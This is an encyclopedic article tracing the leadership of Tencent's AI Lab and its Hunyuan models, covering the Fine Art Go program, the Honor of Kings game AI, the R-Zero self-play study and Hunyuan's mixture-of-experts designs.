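# Leadership of Tencent's AI Lab and Hunyuan models, from Zhang Tong to Jiang Jie and Yao Shunyu

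## The AI Lab's founding and Zhang Tong's directorship, 2016 to 2018

Tencent is a Chinese internet company that started in Shenzhen in 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. It runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ, publishes video games, and has large businesses in online video, payments and cloud computing. By 2025 it had about 116,000 employees. Most of its divisions run their own products, but the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG) supplies shared technology to the whole company. TEG housed the AI Lab, which was Tencent's company-level AI research laboratory from April 2016 until March 2026, and the teams that build Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models.

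Researchers in a laboratory of this kind work on many questions at once, publish papers, and pass a method on to product teams when it seems ready. A team building a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many products can use, instead puts most of its people and computing power into a single system and has to ship it. In 2016 hardly anyone was building models this way, and a technology company that wanted to be strong in AI opened a laboratory. Ten years later Tencent dissolved its laboratory and, as KrASIA (2026) reported, moved the core research staff to the department that builds its large language models.

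Chinese names put the surname first, so Zhang Tong is Dr Zhang. Research papers usually put the surname last, so he signs his as Tong Zhang, and his later colleagues Yu Dong and Jiang Jie sign theirs as Dong Yu and Jie Jiang.

### Yao Xing's lab

Yao Xing, a Tencent vice president, started the AI Lab in April 2016, according to Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab*. Press reports have sometimes wrongly called Zhang Tong its founder. Yao Xing is a different man from Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025.

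Preparations had begun in 2015, according to Synced's *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017), and Tencent said little about the lab in its first year. The lab was meant to serve the whole company, and it was not Tencent's first AI team. Jill Shen, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, listed two others that belonged to particular businesses: WeChat AI, which worked on chatbots and turning voice messages into text, and Youtu Lab, a computer vision group that dated from 2012.

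Yao Xing gave Synced a commercial reason for the investment, citing the view of Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, that Chinese internet companies had first grown on the country's huge population and would now have to compete on technology. Tencent's rival Baidu had moved earlier, hiring the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng as chief scientist in 2014, and Xinhua's *Tencent joins great AI rush* (2017) quoted an analyst who called Tencent relatively late. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in a statement carried by the South China Morning Post's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab* that the company had been developing AI for 18 years, which is a generous count because it starts at Tencent's founding.

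*Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves* (Geng, 2019) dates Zhang Tong's start as executive director to 23 February 2017. Tencent announced the appointment a month later, at the lab's first academic conference in Shenzhen. Zhang had a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and had worked at IBM and Yahoo and as a professor at Rutgers University. He came to Tencent from Baidu, where he ran the Big Data Lab. News of Andrew Ng's resignation from Baidu broke in the same week as Tencent's announcement, and Caixin's *Star Researchers’ Departures Marks Shift in China’s AI Sector* (2019) lists Zhang among the colleagues who left for Tencent after Ng had gone. But if Zhang started in February, he was at Tencent before Ng resigned. Caixin's own figure of 22 months in the job, ending in December 2018, also points to a February start.

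### Papers and products

Tencent (2017) said in a May 2017 announcement that the lab had more than 50 scientists and more than 200 engineers. By January 2018, when Asian Scientist interviewed Zhang for *An AI On The Prize* (2018), it had 70 scientists and 300 engineers. The lab also added a Seattle branch under Yu Dong, a speech recognition specialist whom Tencent hired from Microsoft as deputy director.

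The scientists worked in four fields: machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing. The engineers' job was to turn results into features for Tencent's products. The company named four areas for this work: content (search and recommendation), social networking (chatbots and virtual assistants), online games and cloud services. By September 2018 the areas were games, healthcare, content, social and robotics, according to *AI technology development and applications in healthcare by Tencent*, a presentation by a member of the lab (Wang, 2018). The healthcare work included Miying, an imaging tool that helps doctors with diagnosis. Yao Xing announced a sister laboratory for robotics, Robotics X, in 2018.

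Yao Xing thought the lab stood out because it combined research and engineering. Facebook at the time had separate departments for research (FAIR) and applied machine learning (AML). Yao told Synced that Tencent had put both into one so that research and applications would inform each other. Zhang similarly said the lab would support some of the company's main products, learn from that work, and then offer the mature methods to everyone else through Tencent's cloud.

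By May 2017, Tencent counted more than 100 of its products that used the lab's technology, and Caixin reports that the lab claimed over 100 papers at leading conferences and journals for 2017. Both are the company's own counts, and neither measures how much any product gained. In June 2018 the lab opened a joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus to train doctoral students, with Zhang as one of its two chairs, according to CUHK-Shenzhen's *CUHKSZ-Tencent AI Lab Joint Laboratory launched* (2018).

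Shen reported that company executives said the lab had no key performance indicators (KPIs), the numerical targets companies use to judge teams. The claim is believable for the scientists, but less so for 300 engineers whose work went into other divisions' products, since those divisions had their own targets.

### Fine Art

The lab's best-known early work was Jueyi, or Fine Art in English, a program that plays the board game Go. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team of 13, described the program's development to Synced (2017). On 28 January 2016 Yao Xing messaged him on the company's internal messenger to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested starting with chess if not. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading. On 4 March he had a demonstration version that played like an average amateur. By the end of June it had passed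 the level of a strong amateur, and in August, playing under a pseudonym on Tencent's own Go site, it beat its first professional.

The project was older than the lab, and more than a year old when Zhang Tong arrived. It won its first tournament 24 days into his directorship. Yao Xing and Liu's team deserve the credit for that win, though Zhang was in charge afterward.

Liu openly acknowledged that Fine Art's design came largely from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten a South Korean champion 4–1 in March 2016. Go allows too many continuations for a computer to check them all, so a program must look at only a few and judge them early. Fine Art uses two neural networks: a policy network, which picks out moves worth considering in a given position, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from that position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses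 both. It explores lines of play guided by the policy network's suggestions, scores the positions it reaches with the help of the value network, and spends more time on the lines that score well. The program then plays the move that did best in this search.

Both networks learned from records of human games and from games that the program played against itself. Liu claimed that new methods in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, gave the team better practice games and so a more accurate value network. He said the gain was clearest in capturing races, where each player tries to surround the other's group of stones first. Professional players reviewed the program's games, looked for weaknesses and suggested remedies, but they did not write rules into it. Liu added that Fine Art had not won through sheer computing power, because it used fewer machines than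 DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo. This does not show how its hardware compared with that of the programs it beat.

Fine Art won the Computer Go UEC Cup, a tournament for programs only, in Tokyo in March 2017. *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Yang, 2017) reports a field of 30. Fine Art won all 11 of its games, including a 29-minute final against the Japanese program DeepZenGo. A week later it beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo in an exhibition game without a handicap, and in December 2017 it beat DeepZenGo again in the final of the AI Ryusei, another computer tournament. In January 2018 it gave Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, a two-stone head start and won, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, which cites the International Go Federation.

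These results are strong, but they don't include AlphaGo. Google had declined the invitation to Tokyo, as Sheila Yu (2017) of TechNode reported, and AlphaGo had by then won 60 games in a row. Fine Art won 406 of its 534 games (76 percent) on Tencent's Go site up to 9 March 2017, though that includes its early months. By February it was winning about nine in ten games against national and world champions.

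Liu said Tencent could use its Go program, Fine Art, immediately on its Go site, later in its other games, and perhaps one day in self-driving cars, finance or healthcare. Zhang told Asian Scientist that Fine Art was a test bed for research and that the ideas it produced could be used elsewhere. After the program had been winning for nearly a year, he said Go was still "far from solved".

### What Zhang Tong said about AI

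Zhang trained as a machine learning theorist, and his fullest statement in office, a 2017 interview with Synced, is mostly about theory. He said that theory had guided practice in the days of "shallow" models. In 2010, for example, he and Kai Yu of the NEC laboratory used statistical theory to build image recognition models that did very well in the first ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling photographs. With deep learning, which stacks many layers of artificial neurons, practitioners had built models that worked before anyone could explain why. Zhang did not think they should wait for an explanation, and he expected theorists to catch up and become useful again. But he was unimpressed by much of what the field had begun to publish, in which researchers put together a model quickly, adjusted the parameters, and wrote a paper once the results looked good.

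Yao Xing agreed with him. He added that methods based on experience and rules of thumb would hit a limit, and that filling the gap in theory was an important reason Zhang had joined.

Zhang told Xinhua in March 2017 that Tencent had been driven by products and now wanted to be driven by technology. He would not say how much it was spending. He became more reserved about China's position in AI over time. At the Shenzhen conference in March, he said Chinese AI could match American AI because China's technology companies had trained many people who could handle data and solve practical problems. In June, on a stage in Hong Kong with Andrew Ng, he said the United States was still ahead in AI innovation, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Is Ahead of China in AI Innovation--for Now*, a view compatible with his earlier one because a country can have many skilled engineers and still trail in new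 ideas.

In January 2018 Zhang named natural language as the area most in need of progress and told Asian Scientist that natural speech by AI was probably 15 years away. This was his only dated forecast, and it was too cautious, as chatbots were holding fluent spoken conversations less than seven years later. He was most excited by an early-stage project to use machine learning to study behaviour in virtual worlds, and eventually in the real one, by linking language with vision, speech and action. He said games were useful for studying decisions but were "very simulated".

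At the Hong Kong event, Zhang and Ng both said that scientists should better explain the promises and perils of AI. Ng then spoke about the fear that AI might one day threaten human existence. Searches found no statement by Zhang from these years about any particular danger, and no later reflection on his time at Tencent.

### Departure

Zhang Tong left on 31 December 2018. Rumours spread on the Chinese internet within days, and a Tencent spokesperson then confirmed to Shen that Zhang was returning to academia, but did not name the university or a successor. Geng reported that Zhang Zhengyou, the head of Robotics X, had taken over. Tencent's statement gave no reason for Zhang Tong's departure, and searches found no explanation from him.

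A person familiar with the matter told Caixin that Tencent had put Zhang in charge of AI research for "Honour of Kings", its most lucrative mobile game, and that he had not met the company's expectations. Caixin also quoted an unnamed AI technician at Tencent, who said that the industry no longer had the money to wait for academic research to become a product, and that companies short of funds cut research first. Caixin concluded that Tencent might be shifting its focus from academic research to commercial use.

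This is thin evidence about Zhang. The claim about the game comes from a single unnamed source, who did not say what the expectations were, and the technician was talking about the industry, not Zhang. The idea of a turn towards commerce is also somewhat exaggerated, because the lab had employed about four engineers for every scientist since 2017, and Yao Xing had planned it around products from the start. Events at Baidu do lend the story some support. Most of the AI scientists Baidu had recruited were gone by 2018, and Ng's successor there, Wang Haifeng, held that the industry's survival depended on how well it commercialised the technology. If Caixin's source was right, the absence of formal targets gave Zhang little protection, because Tencent still had expectations of him.

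Zhang went to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where a notice from HKUST (2019) places him in the Department of Mathematics, although Chinese reports had him taking over the computer science department. On 20 March 2019 the university's School of Science agreed to set up a Computer Perception and Intelligent Control Lab with Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm of former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee. Zhang was to lead the lab's research on the theory and algorithms of machine learning and on AI for autonomous systems. *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab* (Li, 2019) reported that he also joined Sinovation as a research partner. In a second TechNode article, Shen described his duties there as advising on the firm's technology investments and early AI projects and helping to train people in its incubator.

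## Zhang Zhengyou and Yu Dong as research leaders, 2017 to 2026

After Zhang Tong resigned at the end of 2018, two former Microsoft researchers led the AI Lab. Zhang Zhengyou, a computer vision specialist, became its director, and Yu Dong stayed on as deputy director in charge of the Seattle branch. Both seem to have stayed much longer than Zhang Tong's 22 months, though several of the dates are unclear from Tencent's public statements.

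### Zhang Zhengyou's two laboratories

Zhang was already well known in his field when he came to Tencent. He had found an easy way to work out how a particular camera scales and bends a scene, which must be done before a computer can measure anything in its photographs. His method requires only pictures of a flat pattern from a few different angles. In 2013 it won him the IEEE's Helmholtz award for papers that have stood the test of time, according to China Daily's *Zhang Zhengyou* (2023).

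When Yao Xing announced the robotics laboratory Robotics X in 2018, he did not say who would run it. Later that day, according to Zhao, the news site NetEase reported that Zhang Zhengyou had resigned from Microsoft after 20 years and would probably join Tencent. He joined, and was head of Robotics X by the time Zhang Tong left.

He probably also took charge of the AI Lab around the start of 2019, since Geng already described him as its head when reporting Zhang Tong's resignation.

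Tencent later made Zhang the first person to reach level 17, the highest grade for its technical staff. The announcement, Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s First T17 Scientist*, is undated but looks back on events of 2020, so the promotion probably came at the end of that year or in 2021. It credits his leadership with a long list of work from both laboratories, including a four-legged robot called Jamoca that can trot, jump and cross a course of raised posts, a wheeled robot that keeps its balance when disturbed, and software for growing crops. The announcement is a company's tribute to a senior employee and does not separate Zhang's own work from his staff's.

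No source gives the date Zhang Zhengyou stopped leading the AI Lab. A May 2023 China Daily profile lists him as director of both the AI Lab and Robotics X, and the AI Lab later came under Jiang Jie, the vice president in charge of Hunyuan. Biographies are unreliable on this point because they are often out of date. A speaker page for a June 2026 workshop, IVMSP 2026's *Zhengyou Zhang*, still calls him director of the AI Lab, which Tencent had dissolved in March. In a July 2026 statement, Tencent (2026) listed him as the company's chief scientist and as director of Robotics X and Futian Lab, a newer robotics research laboratory in Shenzhen.

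### Learning to play Honor of Kings

Caixin's unnamed source linked Zhang Tong's departure to disappointing AI research for the mobile game Honor of Kings. Less than 18 months after he left, the lab had a program that beat professional teams at the game. Zhang Zhengyou was the lab's director at the time, but he was not an author of the paper on the program, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Some of the groundwork also predated his directorship. The 2020 paper cites a 2018 paper, co-written by Zhang Tong, that used the game as a test bed.

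In a MOBA (multiplayer online battle arena), two teams of five fight across a map to destroy each other's home base, with each player controlling one character, or hero. Everyone acts at once, teammates have to cooperate, and each side can see only part of what the enemy is doing, whereas Go players take turns and can both see the whole board.

The choice of heroes makes the problem much harder, because every hero plays differently and a program has to cope with whichever ten appear in a match. OpenAI Five, which had beaten professionals at a similar game, Dota 2, could handle only 17 heroes, which allow about 4.9 million combinations of two teams. With 40 heroes there are about 214 billion. OpenAI had tried 25 heroes, but training became unacceptably slow and the play got worse.

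Tencent's program is a neural network that receives data about the match and chooses each action in parts: what to do, whom to target, and how, such as which direction to move. It learned by playing against itself and earning rewards for things like gathering gold, damaging opponents and destroying towers, which the researchers sorted into five groups. During training, a separate part of the network estimated how well the match was going, using information about the enemy that would normally be hidden. The researchers switched this part off for real matches, so the program played without the hidden information.

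The main new idea was a curriculum. The researchers divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and split each group into two teams that had won about equally often in human games. They trained a separate small network for each group, always with the same two teams. They then trained one larger network to imitate all four. Finally, this network played against itself with teams drawn at random from all 40 heroes.

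The whole process took 14 days on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 ordinary processors. For comparison, the researchers also trained a network on random teams from the start. After 20 days it was still 400 Elo points short of their target, a gap at which the stronger side wins about ten games in eleven.

The researchers used a separate program to pick heroes before a match. It used Monte Carlo tree search, as Fine Art did for Go. Because the winner is not yet known when the draft ends, they trained another network to predict it from the ten heroes alone, using 30 million examples from self-play matches.

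Between 13 February and 30 April 2020, the program played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40 of them (95.2 percent). From 1 to 5 May, Tencent put it into the public version of the game and let only top-ranked players challenge it. It won 627,280 of 642,047 matches (97.7 percent).

The public figure is very precise, but people could play as often as they liked, so the 642,047 matches were not against that many different opponents. The matches against professionals are a better test of skill, but there were only 42, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 99 percent. The program averaged 80.5 actions a minute, against 80.3 for top players, so it did not win by tapping faster. However, it received data directly from the game instead of reading a screen, and both sides could choose from only 40 of the 101 heroes in the game at the time. The program was therefore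 stronger than professionals at a large part of Honor of Kings, but not at the full game mentioned in the paper's title. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats the step from 17 heroes to 40 as a substantial advance.

Tencent also built a tool that uses similar self-play to test whether heroes are balanced. Game designers normally test a change to a hero for months on trial servers. Weaker versions of the program became opponents for ordinary players, and the researchers built a preliminary system to take over when a player's connection drops. One professional coach said his team had tried the program's unusual way of sharing resources and had gained slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game.

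### Zhang's views on embodied AI

Since giving up the AI Lab, Zhang has focused on embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other body. iFeng's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026), a report on a senior hire at Futian Lab, describes the lab as a provincial institution that Tencent built with the IDEA research institute. The lab opened on 15 November 2024. Zhang has said that Tencent would rather supply robot makers with a platform and a "brain" than build more hardware. In July 2025 his two laboratories released such a platform, Tairos, which other companies can connect to their own machines.

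Zhang explained his thinking to reporters at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. *对话腾讯张正友* (Zheng 2026), an interview article for the business outlet Yicai, quotes him as calling today's cleverest AI a "brain in a vat", after the philosophical thought experiment about a brain kept alive without a body. He meant that current models are good at reasoning, writing and answering questions, but do not interact directly with the physical world. They may not understand where an object is or what one can do with it, and they have trouble acting, taking in the result and adjusting as their surroundings change.

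Zhang argued that, in robots, language has to work together with vision, a sense of space, control of the body and feedback from the surroundings. Tencent announced three models for robots at the same conference, and one of them, Hy-Embodied-RxBrain-1.0, combines reasoning in language with an understanding of images.

This is difficult partly because of timing. Zhang put touch feedback at about 1 millisecond and visual feedback at perhaps 30 milliseconds. If a cup starts to slip and a robot waits for the next image before tightening its grip, it ignores roughly 30 readings from its fingers. A large model therefore has to combine signals that arrive at very different speeds, which Zhang considered very important.

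Zhang thought the robots at the conference were too similar, as were the jobs their makers had found for them. Most of those jobs were in industry, where gripping an object a little too hard seldom matters. He wanted more companies to work on care for the elderly. He said it was unacceptable for a robot to crush an old person's bones while helping them walk, and that robots entering the home must be 100 percent safe.

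No machine can meet that standard if it is taken literally, and Zhang did not say how to test for it. But he is right that a robot's experience in factories is little evidence of its safety in a nursing home, because most factory robots have never had to touch a frail person. Tencent says it has tested its new models in elder care, among other settings, but it has not included any results in its statement. Its demonstration robot, part of a project called Xiaoliu, is going into places such as nursing homes so that the team can improve it there.

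Zhang also said that the field had not agreed on a method. Developers of large language models now mostly build them the same way. In robotics, vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, were in fashion in 2025. By 2026 people were talking about world models, which predict how the surroundings will change, but nobody had settled how to build one. Training data is similarly scattered across internet videos, first-person recordings of people handling things, readings from sensor gloves, and records of humans steering robots by remote control. Zhang thought developers would have to combine all of these.

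### Yu Dong and the Seattle lab

Yu Dong joined Microsoft in 1998 and worked there on speech recognition until 2017, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021). He was among the first researchers to apply deep learning to it. In the approach he helped develop, a deep neural network estimates which speech sound each short slice of a recording contains, and an older statistical model strings the sounds together into words. He also co-founded CNTK, Microsoft's free toolkit for building neural networks.

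Tencent announced Yu Dong's appointment and the opening of its Seattle AI lab on 2 May 2017. Yu was to run the lab and lead research on speech recognition and natural language processing. He said he joined because Tencent had a great deal of data and computing power, and many products that could use the results. He also expected the new branch to attract more researchers. By 2021 his title was distinguished scientist and vice general manager.

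Yu's interests widened from recognising speech to building systems that hold a conversation and act on it. His personal page, *Dong Yu*, lists a 2025 survey talk on conversational agents as "collaborative partners" and another that year called "Road Toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His part in Hunyuan is poorly documented. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) credits him with contributions to Hunyuan's text research and to multimodal generation (producing images, sound or video as well as text), but names no specific model.

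### R-Zero

One of the Seattle lab's last projects under Yu Dong is much better documented. People usually improve a language model's mathematics by training it on problems with known answers, which someone has to write and check. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without these human-made problems, arguing that relying on them is expensive and could keep AI from surpassing human intelligence. (The Yu in this citation is Wenhao Yu; Yu Dong is the last of the nine authors.)

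Their method starts with two copies of the same model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver tries to answer them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes a problem and the Solver answers it ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the ten attempts that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|. This is highest when half the attempts agree and zero when they all do. The Challenger loses points for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Training then makes it more likely to write the kind of problem that scored well.
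2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The researchers' program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. This removes easy problems, and also many that are so unclear that the answers scatter.
3. The Solver trains on the remaining problems. It earns one point for an answer that matches the earlier majority and nothing for any other.

Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is true. It can still work because the majority answer from ten attempts is usually more reliable than a single attempt, so the Solver learns to do in one try what it could previously do only by voting. The "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to the extra problems and answers, since the starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text.

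The researchers tested four small models, none of them from the Hunyuan family. After three rounds, the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained Challenger, it reached only 45.0, so learning to write good problems helped. The other models gained roughly two to five points. Despite its higher average, Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly worse on the difficult AIME 2025 competition problems, scoring 9.6 percent instead of 10.3.

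The abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning. This is misleading because, according to the table on the *R-Zero* project page, the number comes from an overall average that includes mathematics. In the paper's table of three general benchmarks, the gain is 4.8 points, which is still notable for a model trained only on mathematics.

More seriously, the improvement does not last. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the majority answers and found that 79 percent were right in the first round but only 63 percent in the third, because the problems were getting harder. Performance eventually fell in every model they followed over more rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

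In a separate check, the small model began to decline when about 71 percent of its training answers were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49 percent, so wrong answers cannot fully explain the decline. The researchers suspect that a model training only on its own output gradually loses variety and reinforces its own biases.

Huang told VentureBeat that the approach was a path towards AI that can surpass human abilities, since human knowledge would no longer limit it. The experiments do not support so much optimism, because something other than a shortage of human problems limited the models after a few rounds. The method also needs questions with one clear answer, so it does not suit creative writing or ordinary conversation. *G-Zero* (2026) addresses this by extending self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) by adding a judge that trains alongside the other two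 models. R-Zero looks more useful as preparation for ordinary training. Models that went through it before training on human-made problems scored up to 2.35 points higher than models trained only on the human-made problems.

### Yu Dong's departure

Pandaily reported on 30 December 2025 that Yu had left Tencent for personal career reasons. It relied on another Chinese outlet, AI Emergence, which cited several unnamed sources, and Tencent had not commented. Yu has since confirmed that he left, but he dates the end of his time at the AI Lab to 2026, so he may have stayed briefly after the report. He is now a vice president of applied research at the American bank Capital One and chief scientific adviser to the Chinese phone maker Transsion.

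## Jiang Jie and the development of Hunyuan, 2023 to 2025

Jiang Jie, a vice president who had spent years building Tencent's data systems, was the executive most closely associated with Hunyuan, the company's most important AI project of these years, up to late 2025. Neither Zhang Zhengyou nor Yu Dong ran it. Chinese press reports later called Jiang Hunyuan's former actual head, but Tencent's own documents are vaguer about who led the project, and other people held similar-sounding titles.

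### From data platforms to large models

In 2016 Jiang was general manager of Tencent's data platform and its chief data expert, according to Synced's *Interview with Tencent Big Data Technology Team* (2017). In a speech that December, also published by Synced, he said the platform started in January 2009. It began with fewer than 100 machines running Hadoop, free software that splits a large job among many computers, and had about 30,000 by 2016.

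The platform first produced reports from stored data, then began processing data as it arrived, and from 2015 concentrated on machine learning. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Tencent was using Spark, a popular data-processing program, which created a bottleneck by sending all the adjustments through a single machine. Jiang said Spark worked for models with ten million dimensions but barely ran, if at all, with 100 million.

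His team's replacement, Angel, split the parameters among many machines, so each computer doing the calculations fetched only the part it needed. With Angel, a model that predicted clicks on videos grew from ten million dimensions to 100 million, while its training time fell from days to half an hour. The project started with four people in 2014 and had more than 30 by the time Jiang spoke to Synced.

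Angel's early models were mostly used to choose advertisements and recommendations and were far simpler than a chatbot. But a large language model poses the same problem of spreading one model over many machines. Nie, Xue and colleagues calculated in *Angel-PTM* (2023) that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, takes about 2,750 gigabytes of memory even if it processes one text at a time. That would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each.

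Angel-PTM, the system they built for Tencent, keeps part of this data in ordinary memory or on disk and moves it to the graphics processors in small blocks. In their tests, it could train models up to about twice as large as existing systems could, and up to 89 percent faster. It also avoided a common problem in which adding processors slows training. With an older system, one of Tencent's models had trained more slowly on 72 graphics processors than on 64.

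Tencent had used Angel-PTM for about a year by then, including for early models named HunYuan, so the name predates the public launch. Jiang was not an author of the paper, but three of its four Tencent authors are also credited on a major Hunyuan model from 2024, which shows how closely the platform and model teams overlapped. In a promotional profile of Angel, China Daily (2024) also describes Hunyuan as built on it and says that a single job can run on more than 10,000 graphics processors.

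Jiang's background therefore prepared him well for engineering large models, but less well for deciding what a model should learn or how to judge its answers.

### The launch and Jiang's views

Jiang announced Hunyuan at Tencent's annual summit in Shenzhen on 7 September 2023 (Cao, 2023, *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*). The model had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Businesses in China could use it through Tencent's cloud, but Tencent did not release a chatbot app for the public, Yuanbao, until May 2024.

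Jiang said China had more than 130 large language models by July and that "a war of a hundred models" had begun, according to Zawya's *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use*. In the earlier interview with Synced, he had said that competition fosters progress and benefits professionals and users.

In *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan*, Cui reports Jiang saying that most of these models were still limited to simple tasks in leisure settings, where mistakes do little harm. Tencent had connected Hunyuan to more than 50 of its own products and services, and wanted it to summarise meetings and write spreadsheet formulas, where invented answers, or hallucinations, can do more harm. Jiang said Hunyuan had reduced hallucinations by at least 30 percent.

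That number is hard to interpret. The Asia Business Daily's *Tencent, with 1.3 Billion WeChat Users, Launches AI Chatbot HunYuan* presents it as a comparison with Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, but Cui's report mentions no comparison. Tencent left the figure out of its English statement on the launch. A reduction is also little evidence of reliability without knowing how often the other model invented things.

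In the same statement, Tencent called Hunyuan its proprietary model. It quoted Jiang on the company's "comprehensive embrace of large models" and described a progression from algorithms to machine learning frameworks to AI infrastructure. Training a model from scratch requires all three, and Jiang had worked on the last two for years.

Jiang had favoured releasing software openly since well before Hunyuan. He told Synced that Tencent's platform had grown out of free software and that he wanted to give something back. He also expected outside developers to improve Angel and build on it. Asked about privacy in the same interview, he listed Angel's safeguards, such as access controls, encryption and audit logs. Searches found no statement by Jiang about wider risks from AI.

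### Whether Jiang led Hunyuan

In its launch statement, Tencent called Jiang only "Vice President". In 2024, the Chinese press described a colleague, Liu Yuhong, as the head of Hunyuan. According to iFeng, Liu Wei was Hunyuan's technical head until Hu Han took over in January 2025.

The credits of two technical reports give some evidence of Jiang's role. Sun, Chen and colleagues' *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) lists 108 central contributors in non-alphabetical order, ending with Liu Yuhong, Wang Di and Jiang Jie. In computer science the last place usually goes to the most senior person, so this supports the view that Jiang was in charge. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, lists people alphabetically in two groups. Hu Han is a "core contributor", while Jiang, Liu Yuhong and Wang Di are "contributors", which suggests that these three did not do most of the hands-on work.

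The technical lead's job was probably narrower than the title suggests. iFeng describes Hu's job as developing multimodal models, and Cheng, in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, says Hu led work on vision models before moving to a research group in the language department. Hu had come from Microsoft Research Asia, where he worked on computer vision. Liu Wei is not among the 108 people credited for Hunyuan-Large, a text model, which would make sense if Liu had also worked mainly on images and video.

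These roles are compatible. Jiang was an executive above several departments, while Liu Yuhong worked more closely on the language model, and Liu Wei and then Hu Han were responsible for part of the research. Building Hunyuan required people who could clean data, keep thousands of processors busy and design models, and they worked in different parts of Tencent. Some, reportedly including Yu Dong, were at the AI Lab. It is fair to say that Jiang led the organisation that built Hunyuan, but there is no good evidence that he designed the models himself.

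Jiang also took over the AI Lab from Zhang Zhengyou sometime between May 2023 and the lab's closure in March 2026. Searches found no announcement of the appointment.

### Hunyuan-Large

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large for download in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of each layer consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each token. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through all the parameters.

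Hunyuan-Large has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 16 specialised experts, of which the router picks the one with the highest score. The model has 389 billion parameters in total and uses 52 billion of them for each token. One can work out where these numbers come from. Suppose an expert has E billion parameters, counted across all layers, and the parts that every token uses anyway have R billion. Then:

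- All 17 experts together: R + 17E = 389
- The two experts that a token uses: R + 2E = 52

If all the experts are the same size, subtracting the second line from the first gives 15E = 337, so each expert has about 22.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model has about 7 billion. A token passes through 7 + 22.5 + 22.5 = 52 billion parameters, or 13 percent of the total. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may use a different expert and the computers must keep all 389 billion parameters ready.

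Routers often send too many tokens to the same expert. Many systems drop the excess during training, which wastes data. Tencent's researchers instead sent those tokens at random to other experts that had room. Because the shared expert processed about 16 times as much text as any specialised one, the researchers also made smaller training adjustments to the specialised experts.

A language model also stores data about the text it has already processed, which takes up a lot of memory for long documents. Hunyuan-Large's 80 attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, share eight sets of this data instead of having one each, which cuts the memory needed to a tenth. Each pair of neighbouring layers also shares its data, which halves that amount, for a total saving of 95 percent.

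To choose the model's size, the researchers trained a series of small models and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that about 58 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens would make the best use of their computing budget, but settled on 52 billion and 7 trillion. Nearly 1.5 trillion of those tokens were synthetic. AI models wrote questions based on web pages, books and code, rewrote the questions to be clearer and harder, and answered them. Another model and consistency checks then removed the poor answers.

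*Hunyuan-Large* compares the finished model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses nearly eight times as many parameters per token and therefore much more computation. Hunyuan-Large scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (89.9 against 87.3), and on the MATH benchmark (77.4 against 73.8). It scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (42.4 against 51.1). The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which the abstract says Hunyuan-Large outperforms, also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, at 46.7.

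The report has no limitations section, and its text does not discuss the GPQA result. It lists the model's maximum input as 256,000 tokens, but its long-document tests stop at 128,000. At that length Hunyuan-Large did better than the smaller Llama model, though it did slightly worse on one test with shorter texts.

According to *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, the model was free only for developers outside the European Union with fewer than 100 million monthly users. These terms covered most developers but excluded Tencent's largest rivals.

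### Hunyuan-TurboS

Tencent launched Hunyuan-TurboS in February 2025 and published its technical report in May. It is another mixture-of-experts model, with 560 billion parameters, 56 billion of them active for each token. Tencent trained it on 16 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for Hunyuan-Large.

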